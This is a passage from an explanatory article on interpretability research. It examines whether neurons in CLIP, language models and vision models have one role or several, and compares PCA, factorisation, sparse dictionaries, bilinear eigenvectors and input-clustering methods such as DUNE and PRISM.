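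To compare neurons and pairs more systematically, Bu and Gandelsman took the ten images with the largest contributions for each and calculated their inertia. Inertia is normally the sum of the squared distances from each image's vector to the group's average, so a low value means the images are alike. For ten vectors of length one, it would be 0 if all were identical, 1.8 if nine were identical and one was at right angles to them, and 5 if there were two groups of five identical vectors at right angles to each other.

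Bu and Gandelsman report far more low-inertia pairs than low-inertia neurons, but these are raw counts, and the smaller model has 48 pairs for every neuron. If 2 per cent of each had low inertia, that model would still have 48 times as many low-inertia pairs as low-inertia neurons. To show that pairs tend to be purer, one would have to compare proportions, or compare each neuron with its own pairs. Inertia is also calculated from only the ten images that activate a pair most strongly, so it would not reflect a concept that activates the pair more weakly.

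### How one direction can serve several concepts

Superposition, the leading explanation for mixed neurons, doesn't require a neuron's effects to point in more than one direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent several input features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. One network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

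Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31. When only one feature is present, the signal along a neighbouring feature's direction is still 31 per cent of its full strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The two features on the far side of the pentagon have a similarity of −0.81, which does less harm because the network's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. Interference can be much smaller in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

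The same trade-off can apply to what a neuron writes. Suppose "ship" and "car" are directions at right angles, and a neuron fires for pictures of either a ship or a car, always writing both directions in equal amounts. Its effects are perfectly rank-one. But on a picture of a ship, the car half of its output is wrong, and the output has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the ship direction.

Other neurons can correct this. If two more neurons fire for ships, one writing ship + lamp and the other ship + dog, the total is 3 × ship + car + lamp + dog, and its similarity to the ship direction rises to 0.87. With ten such neurons, each with a different second concept, it reaches 0.95. The network can therefore represent a ship accurately even though none of these neurons has "ship" as its only concept.

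Later neurons can also remove the unwanted parts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which one neuron represents cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another represents dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later neuron for cars receives two signals and passes its threshold. Neurons for cats or dumbbells receive only one signal and do not fire. The second-order path from a CLIP neuron to the output has no such threshold, so unwanted parts stay in the image representation, though they need not change the predicted class.

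Unusual combinations of features can break this arrangement. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can combine features in ways that natural data never do. Experiments on toy models and an image classifier in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is at least one reason such attacks work. The images that fooled CLIP fit this account because they combined concepts that rarely appear together in photographs. However, learned associations could also explain why those images fooled CLIP, so they don't confirm that superposition is the cause.

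The toy models don't settle the question for CLIP either. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. But their models do show that a network can gain from reusing a direction for unrelated features, so a mixed direction isn't necessarily a measurement error or a failure of training.

### Triggers and output directions

The number of things that trigger a neuron can vary independently of the number of directions in which it pushes. Each cell of the table contains a plausible example.

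| | One main output direction | Several output directions |
|---|---|---|
| **One kind of trigger** | CLIP neuron 4 has its largest effects on winter scenes and writes towards "snowy" and "frost" | CLIP-ResNet neuron 624 responds to butterflies and writes along a different direction through each head |
| **Several kinds of trigger** | CLIP neuron 2914 has large effects on images of cars and of boats, and writes towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet" | A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions |

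The columns for the three CLIP neurons are uncertain, because neither CLIP study gives a variance share for neuron 4, 2914 or 624 individually.

The GPT2-Medium neuron comes from Black and colleagues, who examined what activates it but not how it affects the output. Its indirect effects probably differ between a comma and an adjective, because different neurons are active alongside it in each case and later layers respond to the combination. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a similar neuron in a Llama model, with three separate activation patterns, but also does not measure its output directions.

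A neuron's column also depends on which effect a researcher measures, since direct effects alone would put every transformer neuron in the left column. A variance share can help decide a neuron's column, but not its row.

### Could a mixed direction be one concept without a name?

Calling a direction "mixed" assumes that existing human words pick out the right concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines form different concepts, and that researchers should invent new words for those that only machines have. Their best example is AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Researchers extracted new concepts from it and taught them to four top grandmasters. Before that, someone describing each concept in familiar chess terms might have thought it was an odd mixture.

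On this view, neuron 2914 may have one role. A motorhome, a yacht, a cabriolet and a stretch limousine are all vehicles that people buy or hire for leisure or show. Cirrus is a type of cloud and also a manufacturer of light aircraft. The pinstriped suit matches a theme of wealth. The Bullmastiff's neck folds don't match it, but in a list of 128 texts, a few are bound to be there only because they improve the fit.

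This reinterpretation is a little too easy, because a determined reader can find a theme in almost any four words. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers tend to see familiar, human-like concepts in networks. Giving a neuron a new name doesn't show that the network treats its triggers as one thing.

The lists are poor evidence on whether one direction means one concept, because the text vectors overlap. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) explains that a vector has no unique description when there are more building blocks than dimensions, and that overlap between the blocks influences which ones a method selects. CLIP's joint space has 512 dimensions and the largest pool has 30,000 words, so many different lists can describe the same direction about equally well.

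Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) show in *From Weights to Concepts* that how mixed a direction appears can depend heavily on the method used to describe it. They described directions taken from the weights of CLIP's attention heads as lists of concepts, and had a language model rate each list from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly coherent). A version of matching pursuit that allows only positive coefficients reconstructed the directions well, but often chose disjointed concepts, even with only five per list. Choosing the concepts nearest to each direction gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which barely improved as the lists grew.

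Their own method scores each candidate concept on how well it matches the residual and how similar it is to the concepts already on the list. The resulting lists were coherent and still rebuilt the directions closely. For example, one direction had the concepts "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "winter buds". Some of the mixing in the CLIP neuron lists could therefore come from matching pursuit, which does not reward choosing related words. But a method that rewards similarity will also tend to produce a coherent list even for a direction that mixes unrelated concepts.

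The pool of descriptions can also mislead. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the pool contains only "red" and "apple", a search for the nearest word will find one and miss the other, while a sum of words may present a single idea as two. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues suggested three reasons why some attention heads lacked a clear role: the head might have no coherent property, the pool might not include a description of its property, or it might have a clear role only in combination with other heads. All three could apply to neurons too.

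The images are stronger evidence of mixing than the word lists, because they don't depend on a pool of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by how similar its activating images are, as measured by DINOv2, a separate image model. When people chose the more focused of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were close and 94 per cent when they were far apart. The highest score for an original CLIP unit was 0.01, compared with 0.57 to 1.00 for units that sparse autoencoders learned.

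However, the original units in that study were coordinates of the class token's vector, not MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that such coordinates have no special status, so there is little reason to expect each to match a concept. A low score also couldn't rule out an unfamiliar concept, because images can have something in common that people wouldn't notice and DINOv2 wouldn't detect.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

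A real concept should extend to new cases. If neuron 2914 detects luxury vehicles, it should respond to a private jet and ignore a battered rowing boat. If it combines cars with boats, the rowing boat should activate it and the jet may not. The chess study suggests a version of this test that doesn't require naming the concept. Researchers could show people examples of images that do and don't activate the neuron, then ask them to sort new ones. The neuron more likely represents one concept if people can sort the images correctly with a single rule, and a mixture if they need two separate rules.

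Another test is to retrain the network from a different random starting point. Elhage and colleagues note that features tend to form reliably across models. If cars and boats share a neuron because the network represents a concept that covers both, they should often share one in the new network too, but if they share it only to save space, the new network may pair cars with something else. Similar training images could still produce the same accidental pairing twice, so a repeated pairing would be weaker evidence for a shared concept than a changed pairing would be against one.

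A larger network would provide a further check. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On that definition, neuron 2914 is mixed if larger versions of CLIP have separate neurons for cars and boats, and has one role if they use a single neuron for both. The definition usefully includes features that people don't understand.

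Researchers could also test images of boats after removing only the part of the neuron's output effect that points from boats towards cars. Superposition predicts that accuracy would stay the same or improve, because the removed part is interference. If the network uses the whole direction as one concept, removing part of it should make the neuron less useful. The test would need images on which that neuron matters, or a group of neurons with the same mixture. Neither CLIP study reports any of these tests for its neurons.

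## Can the second and later components be read as further roles?

A neuron with two roles will rarely have one component for each, because PCA finds orthogonal directions that capture the most variance, whether or not they match roles. So when the first component mixes several concepts, the later ones are unlikely to separate them. The later components do carry information, since adding a second component per neuron in CLIP-ResNet recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by keeping only one.

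### Two effects 60 degrees apart

Suppose a neuron pushes the output along either of two directions, *a* and *b*, equally often and equally strongly, and the directions are 60 degrees apart. In two dimensions, *a* could be (1, 0) and *b* (0.5, 0.87). Without centring, PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix:

```
M  =  ½ × (a aᵀ + b bᵀ)

M (a + b)  =  0.75 × (a + b)
M (a − b)  =  0.25 × (a − b)
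```

The first component lies halfway between the two effects, 30 degrees from each, and accounts for 75 per cent of the squared length. The second is the difference between them and accounts for the other 25 per cent. The neuron never pushes in either of these directions. If *a* meant "boat" and *b* meant "car", the first component would be a blend of the two and the second would be "boat but not car". Centring doesn't help, because it leaves only the difference, which then accounts for 100 per cent, as in the earlier example of a neuron with an 80/20 split between two uses.

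Components must be perpendicular, so if the first matches one role exactly, the second can match another only if the two roles are also perpendicular. Suppose *a* and *b* are 60 degrees apart, and the neuron pushes along *a* 80 per cent of the time and along *b* 20 per cent. The first uncentred component is 7 degrees from *a*, but the second is 37 degrees from *b*. This is likely to matter in CLIP, where text vectors lie within a cone and therefore tend to be less than 90 degrees apart.

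The order of the components can also be misleading. PCA ranks them by variance, so if all of a neuron's pushes are equally strong, a use that occurs on 1 per cent of its active images contributes only about 1 per cent of the total squared length. That use could determine the model's answer on those images and still be hard to distinguish from noise in the later components.

When two eigenvalues are equal, PCA can't determine the directions of their components. If *a* and *b* are perpendicular and equally common, every direction in their plane accounts for half the total squared length, so the software returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can turn both components by about 45 degrees, although the plane they span stays the same. If *a* and *b* are equally common but 89 degrees apart, the first component again lies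 halfway between them. If they are perpendicular but occur 51 and 49 per cent of the time, the components coincide with *a* and *b*.

### Other ways to split the same effects

Several other methods also describe data with a few directions, but don't require them to be perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, compares what these methods assume. The table applies those assumptions to the 60-degree example, with each method set to find two directions.

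| Method | Main assumption | Directions it finds |
|---|---|---|
| PCA without centring | Directions are perpendicular | Halfway between *a* and *b*, and their difference |
| Non-negative factorisation | Directions and amounts contain no negative numbers | *a*, and any direction between 60 and 90 degrees from it |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | Amounts are not negative | Any pair with *a* and *b* between them |
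| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Amounts vary independently | Not *a* and *b*, because each use excludes the other |
| Sparse dictionary | Each effect needs only a few directions | *a* and *b*, if each effect may use only one direction |

Non-negative factorisation builds every effect by adding parts, so it can't return a difference such as *a* − *b*, which has a negative coordinate. But it can build *b* from (1, 0) and (0, 1) as easily as it can use *b* itself as a part. Barez and colleagues note that the answer becomes unique under further assumptions, such as each part appearing almost alone in at least one example. That assumption would rule out (0, 1), since none of the neuron's effects point in that direction. A more basic obstacle is that network activations and effects in CLIP's joint space contain negative numbers.

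Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the amounts. It therefore suits real activations, which can be negative, but even more sets of directions fit the data equally well. In the example, directions at −10 and 70 degrees reproduce every effect as well as the true ones at 0 and 60.

ICA finds directions along which the amounts vary independently. On the images where this neuron is active, a push along *a* rules out a push along *b*, so the two amounts are strongly dependent. Across all images, the dependence could be much weaker. If each use occurred on 1 per cent of all images and the neuron was silent on the rest, the correlation between the two amounts would be only about −0.01, and ICA should come close to *a* and *b*. If the two uses switched on and off independently, ICA would recover both, while PCA would still return the blend and the difference,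 with 75 and 25 per cent of the variance even after centring. ICA also requires amounts that don't follow a bell curve, and its standard version can't find more directions than there are dimensions.

A sparse dictionary seems the best match for a neuron that does one thing at a time. If each effect can use only one direction, *a* and *b* reproduce the example perfectly, but PCA's components don't. Researchers can fit the dictionary with K-SVD, which alternates between choosing directions for each effect and improving those directions, or with a sparse autoencoder, which is much faster once trained but may need more directions to describe each effect.

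The result still depends on the settings. If some images trigger both uses at once, a dictionary with three directions that allows only one per effect would learn *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and so appear to find a third role. If the two uses always occurred together in the same proportions, none of these methods could separate them from the effects alone.

### Eigenvectors from the weights of a bilinear layer

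In one kind of network, researchers can calculate components from the weights, without choosing a sample of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, a simple relative of the gated layers in Llama and Gemma. A bilinear neuron takes two linear readings of its input *x* and multiplies them:

```
activation  =  (w·x) × (v·x)  =  xᵀ (w vᵀ) x
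```

Each entry of the neuron's interaction matrix, *w v*ᵀ, gives the weight of one pair of input coordinates. Swapping *w* and *v* leaves the activation unchanged, so the average of the two versions, *B* = ½(*w v*ᵀ + *v w*ᵀ), describes the same neuron. *B* is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors.

*B* is the sum of two rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most two. If *w* and *v* have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is *c*, then

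```
B (w + v)  =   (1 + c)/2 × (w + v)
B (w − v)  =  −(1 − c)/2 × (w − v)
```

For readings 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. As with the two pushes, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of *w* and *v*, while the neuron uses *w* and *v* themselves. The rank falls to one only if the readings are parallel. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) uses the original matrix, *w v*ᵀ, which always has rank one. Whether the neuron counts as rank-one or rank-two therefore depends partly on notation. Either way, the matrix describes the neuron's input role, and the neuron's direct effect still lies along one direction.

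Pearce and colleagues mostly applied the method to a chosen output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. They added up the interaction matrices of all the neurons in the layer, weighting each by how strongly the neuron writes along that direction. The sum can have many eigenvectors, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and the layer's output along the chosen direction is

λ₁(*e*₁·*x*)² + λ₂(*e*₂·*x*)² + …

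Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. The input's dot product with each eigenvector is squared, so an input can activate an eigenvector by matching either its positive or its negative part, but if it matches both, the two matches cancel.

In small models trained on images of handwritten digits, few eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected its bottom segment. These are recognisable patterns, but the first two look more like one role split in two than separate roles. The leading eigenvectors were fairly stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

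Pearce, Dooms and Rigg's *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also gives an example of components that make sense only together. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 usually lacks, so it probably cancels the mistake. If we labelled the components separately, we would conclude that a 4 raises the model's score for 1. The second positive eigenvector has a different problem, because its positive and negative parts match 1s with different slopes.

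The earlier paper also looked at a one-layer language model trained on children's stories. For the word "swim", compared with other verbs, one of the later positive eigenvectors responded to aquatic animals, and one of the negative ones to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain and puddles. The top positive eigenvector was harder to interpret than these. It responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" can be the start of "swimsuit".

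A circuit in a six-layer model, which Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked, shows how the eigenvectors can differ from the concepts that a computation combines. The circuit computes an output feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Its strongest interactions resemble a logical AND of a negation such as "not" and a feature that promotes negative words. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the equal and opposite pair expected for a product of two perpendicular readings. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more. Neither eigenvector represents negation or sentiment alone. Together, they approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

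They also tested many output features that sparse autoencoders had found in three language models. On inputs where a feature was active, the activation computed from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but improved the autoencoder's reconstruction error only slightly. A low-rank result can therefore depend on which output directions a researcher chooses as well as on the layer itself.

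Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors need not be monosemantic and may be harder to interpret because they are perpendicular to each other. Their method also requires a bilinear layer, which *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls an unconventional design choice. That paper instead converts ordinary MLPs into polynomials.

Later work on bilinear autoencoders, which describe a model's activations using products of readings, moves away from interpreting single directions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that low-rank constraints are often too restrictive, because activations typically span all the available dimensions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that its method recovers a stable input subspace even though the individual units disagree. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some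 directions, such as the plane containing *a* and *b*.

### Subspaces and axes in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty when they used PCA to find what makes a brain cell fire. In spike-triggered covariance, they show an animal random patterns and collect those that came just before each of the cell's electrical pulses, or spikes. They then look for directions along which the collected patterns vary more or less than the full set. Extra variance indicates a pattern that excites the cell, and reduced variance indicates one that suppresses it. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) notes that the original method is guaranteed to work only if the patterns shown follow a Gaussian distribution, and extends it to other cases.

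Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied the method to 59 cells in macaque visual cortex. Standard models described each cell with one or two filters (patterns that the cell compares with what the animal sees), but many cells needed more. One cell had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters in addition to a weak average pattern. Its six strongest filters of each kind formed pairs in which one filter was a shifted copy of the other. In the standard model, such a pair lets the cell respond to a pattern regardless of its exact position, so two components can serve one role.

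The extra components affected the cells' responses. When Rust and colleagues showed one cell a movie of its sixth filter, the cell responded strongly, whereas the two-filter model predicted only a weak response. They still warn against treating the filters as literal mechanisms. Another set of filters that spans the same subspace can give an equivalent model, so the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. The data also do not determine the number of roles, because the number of filters the method detected depended partly on how many spikes the researchers recorded.

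If a brain cell were bilinear, so that its firing rate rose and fell with the product of two readings, *w* and *v*, spike-triggered covariance would show an excitatory axis along *w* + *v* and a suppressive one along *w* − *v* (for readings of equal length), instead of *w* and *v* themselves. To recover *w* and *v*, a researcher would have to search the plane containing those two axes for directions that make the response simple to describe, here as a product. This requires a guess about the computation, which the covariance alone doesn't supply.

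A second component can also describe a change in the first. In *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*, Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025) recorded from H1, a neuron that detects motion in the blue bottle fly. They measured its response filter, the average motion just before a spike, at 15 levels of contrast in each of six contexts, which differed in the range of contrasts the fly saw. They stacked the 90 filters, each with 100 time points, into one table and applied singular value decomposition. Only two components stood out from those of random tables with similar entries.

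The first component gave the filter's basic shape. Adding different amounts of the second moved its peak and changed its width. A single response that changes its timing would produce this pattern, because shifting a smooth curve slightly is almost the same as adding a small multiple of its slope. The second component was still informative, since its amount depended on absolute contrast, while the amount of the first depended mainly on contrast relative to the range in that context. But the neuron was detecting motion throughout, so the second component should not be counted as another role.

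### PCA directions as handles on concepts

A good way to test whether a direction corresponds to a concept is to use it to detect or produce that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma language models. Its PCA method took the model's activations on texts that contained a concept, subtracted their mean and kept the first component as the concept's direction. For detection, it scored each text by how far its activations lay along that direction. For steering, it added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generated text.

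| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The detection figure is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. A language-model judge gives the steering score, which combines the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following. PCA's first component detected concepts better than chance, but much worse than a simple difference between averages. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so *AxBench* may underrate them, but this doesn't improve the result for PCA.

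PCA may perform poorly because the concept accounts for less variance than other differences between the texts, such as topic or style. Barez and colleagues also blame the mismatch between variance and the information of interest. They add that PCA can beat sparse autoencoders at some tasks that involve locating information in a model, though it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels. Centring could also weaken PCA when every text contains the concept. If the concept adds the same vector to each text's activations, subtracting the average removes that vector, and PCA can find only how the texts differ from one another. However, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they also included texts without the concept.

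These results concern the activations of whole layers, so they can't show how well PCA describes a single neuron's effects, which vary in far fewer ways. They also cover only first components. To test a neuron's second component, a researcher could remove that component from the neuron's effect and check whether this impairs one recognisable ability and leaves the others intact.

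## What do methods that group a neuron's inputs find?

PCA summarises what a neuron does to the output. Another family of methods starts from the inputs that make the neuron fire and sorts them into groups. These methods can find several uses for a neuron even when all its effects lie along one direction. Most of them follow the same recipe:

1. Collect inputs, such as image patches or passages of text, that strongly activate the neuron.
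2. Describe each input with a vector.
3. Cluster the vectors, so that similar inputs end up in the same group.
4. Label each group, by eye or with a language model.

The methods differ most in the second step. Some use a separate model, such as CLIP, to describe what the input contains. Others record which parts of the network made the neuron fire.

### Describing an input by what drove the neuron

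Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, multiplied each number a neuron reads by its weight, but kept the products as a list, called a neuron embedding, instead of adding them up. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 3 and 1. If it reads 4, 0 and 2 from one input, the products are (8, 0, 2), which add up to 10. If it reads 0, 3 and 2 from another, they are (0, 9, 2), which add up to 11. The totals are similar, but the lists show that the neuron fired mainly because of the first number in one case and the second number in the other.

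Foote applied this to GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 passages that brought it to at least 75 per cent of its maximum activation, then merged similar passages into groups. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had almost 50 times as many passages for its common use as for its rare one. PCA would probably leave such a rare use among its last components. But with at most 100 passages per neuron, the rare use had only about two examples.

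Multiplying the readings by the weights before clustering gave Foote tighter groups that were further apart. The typical distance within a group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But the two figures in each pair come from different spaces, so they show that the groups are tidier without showing that they are more meaningful.

The groups can also depend on the axes used to write down the network's vectors. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1) and receives inputs (2, 0) from one passage and (0, 2) from another. Multiplying each input by its weight gives the lists of products (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, so the passages fall into different groups. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0) and the inputs become (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). Both lists of products are now (2, 0), so the passages fall into the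 same group, although the products add up to 2 for both passages on either set of axes.

GPT2-small's neurons read from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status according to Elhage and colleagues. If they are right, some of Foote's groups could be artifacts of an arbitrary choice of axes. The problem is smaller for a unit that reads directly from other neurons, because each of those neurons applies its own nonlinearity, which gives its axis a special status.

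### Splitting a unit without changing the model

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, used the same products, which they call contribution vectors, to split units into separate parts. (DUNE stands for "disentangling units with no error".) Their main experiment used a version of the vision model DINOv2. The units they split were the 768 coordinates of what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not the layer's neurons. Each unit is a weighted sum of the activations of 3,072 neurons. DUNE treats each unit as follows:

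1. Find the tokens on which the unit is most active. The main experiment used 400,000 tokens from ImageNet's training images.
2. For each token, multiply the unit's incoming weights by the activations of the neurons it reads. Scale the resulting vector to length one, so that it records which neurons contributed but not how strongly the unit fired.
3. Cluster these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups, chooses their number and leaves ambiguous points out.
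4. Average the vectors in each group to get a profile of the neurons that drive it.
5. Create one subunit per group and divide the original weights among the subunits. If a neuron contributes clearly more to some groups than to the rest, their subunits share its whole weight. Otherwise, all the subunits get equal parts.
6. Add up the subunits' activations to restore the original unit.

In the example with weights of 2, 3 and 1, suppose the first input is typical of a group of dogs and the second of a group of violins. The first neuron contributes only to dogs and the second only to violins, while the third contributes about equally to both. The dog subunit therefore gets weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit gets (0, 3, 0.5). On the dog picture, the two subunits' activations are 9 and 1, which add up to the original 10. On the violin picture, they are 1 and 10, which add up to 11.

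The sum is exact even if the weights are divided at random. DUNE's perfect score for preserving the model's behaviour therefore follows from the algebra, as does the perfect accuracy of the neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet. The experiments had to establish whether the subunits are more coherent than the original units.

DUNE builds on PURE, a 2024 method that also groups a neuron's inputs by the upstream components that contributed to its activation. Bağcı and colleagues explain that PURE uses k-means, a clustering algorithm that requires the researcher to choose the number of groups in advance. PURE also leaves the network unchanged, so it sorts a neuron's inputs without creating parts that a researcher can inspect or switch off.

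### How DUNE compares with PCA

The table shows two of the measures of coherence, both as percentages. The first is the average similarity of the 100 images that most activate a unit, measured with DINOv2's own vectors. The second is how well one concept predicts a unit's activation across a set of test images, including those that activate it weakly.

| Units in DINOv2 | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy | Variation preserved |
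|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 | Same as original | 100% |
| PCA, 192 components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| PCA, all 768 components | 23.4 | 9.1 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

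The random split barely improved on the original units, so DUNE's advantage doesn't come just from having more and smaller parts. When PCA kept all its components, they were less coherent than the original units. Keeping only a quarter of them made each one easier to predict from a concept but lost some accuracy. These results are for PCA on a whole layer, though, not on the effects of a single neuron.

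Using DINOv2 both to supply the units and to judge them could favour some methods. A variant that formed its groups directly from DINOv2's activation vectors scored 80.1 on image similarity but only 25.7 on prediction. Bağcı and colleagues therefore also compared images using CLIP, with two measures adapted from SemanticLens, a method for inspecting vision models. "Clarity" is the average similarity of a unit's 30 most activating images. "Polysemanticity" is the distance between the centres of two groups formed by splitting those images.

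DUNE raised clarity from 59.9 to 68.0 per cent and lowered polysemanticity from 23.5 to 15.1 per cent. PCA raised clarity slightly, to 62.8 per cent, but left polysemanticity unchanged. DUNE's gains here are smaller than those in the table, and DUNE does not always lead. Three vision-language models compared pairs of image sets for coherence, and picked semi-non-negative factorisation in 78 per cent of its comparisons and DUNE in 67 per cent. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE scored 18.5 for prediction from one concept, compared with 18.2 for the original units.

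The effect of the clustering algorithm is less clear than that of the contribution vectors. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered image similarity to 52.7 but slightly raised prediction from one concept, to 35.6.

### Testing the groups against chance

Any collection of photographs will split into groups of some kind, so a method needs a baseline. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built baselines into a score for channels in the last two blocks of ResNet-50. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel, described them with CLIP, and sorted them into between two and five groups. Their index multiplies three scores:

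- Separation: how much closer each patch is to its own group than to the nearest other group.
- Agreement with labels: how well the groups match the classes of the images that the patches came from.
- Ease of naming: how much better each group matches its best text than its second-best, averaged over the groups.

Before multiplying the three scores, they compare each one with 20 randomised versions and convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. A channel at chance on all three would have an index of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

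The baseline for labels is sound, because it shuffles which patches belong to which group. The baseline for separation is flawed. According to the paper, it rotates all the patch vectors together, which leaves every distance unchanged. The randomised score should therefore equal the real one, apart from any randomness in the clustering, and every channel should come out near 0.5. But Gupta and Kumar report that the separation score perfectly distinguishes real channels in the last block from randomised ones, so their code presumably does something the paper doesn't describe. A more informative baseline would cluster 50 patches chosen without regard to the channel.

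The naming score is also limited because it is calculated for each group separately. Two groups that both clearly match "dog" would score well, so a high index doesn't guarantee that a channel's groups are unrelated.

Gupta and Kumar's main example is channel 1680. About 54% of its patches show column-like vertical structures, and the other 46% show foliage or other textured backgrounds. (The caption gives 54% and 44%, which don't add up to 100%.) Channel 1721, which scores lower on the index, fires consistently for dog faces, with small subgroups for different poses.

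They then tested whether the groups cause the channels to fire. For ten channels with a high index, they replaced the most activating patch in an image and measured the activation at that position. Substituting another patch from the same group raised activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. Substituting a patch from the channel's other group, or one chosen for an unrelated channel, lowered it. Changes elsewhere in the image did not raise activation similarly.

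The drop for patches from the other group is surprising, since every patch in both groups is among the 50 that activate the channel most. The channel may respond to a patch together with its surroundings, so that foliage activates it less when pasted into a picture of columns than in its original image. The test measures only what activates the channel, not how the channel affects the output.

The rankings are unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original, even though all 40 patches were among the 50. With ten patches, the correlation was 0.21. When they changed the text encoder, the old and new naming scores had a correlation of about 0.21. The index may help researchers find channels to study more closely, but a channel's exact rank is not very informative.

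### Grouping passages and explanations in language models

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that groups whole passages of text. For each neuron, PRISM takes 1,000 passages spread evenly across the top 1 per cent of activation, rather than only the strongest. A separate language model turns each passage into a vector, k-means sorts the vectors into five groups, and another language model describes each group. To test a description, the researchers had a model write ten texts that fit it, then calculated the chance that one of these texts activated the neuron more than a random text did.

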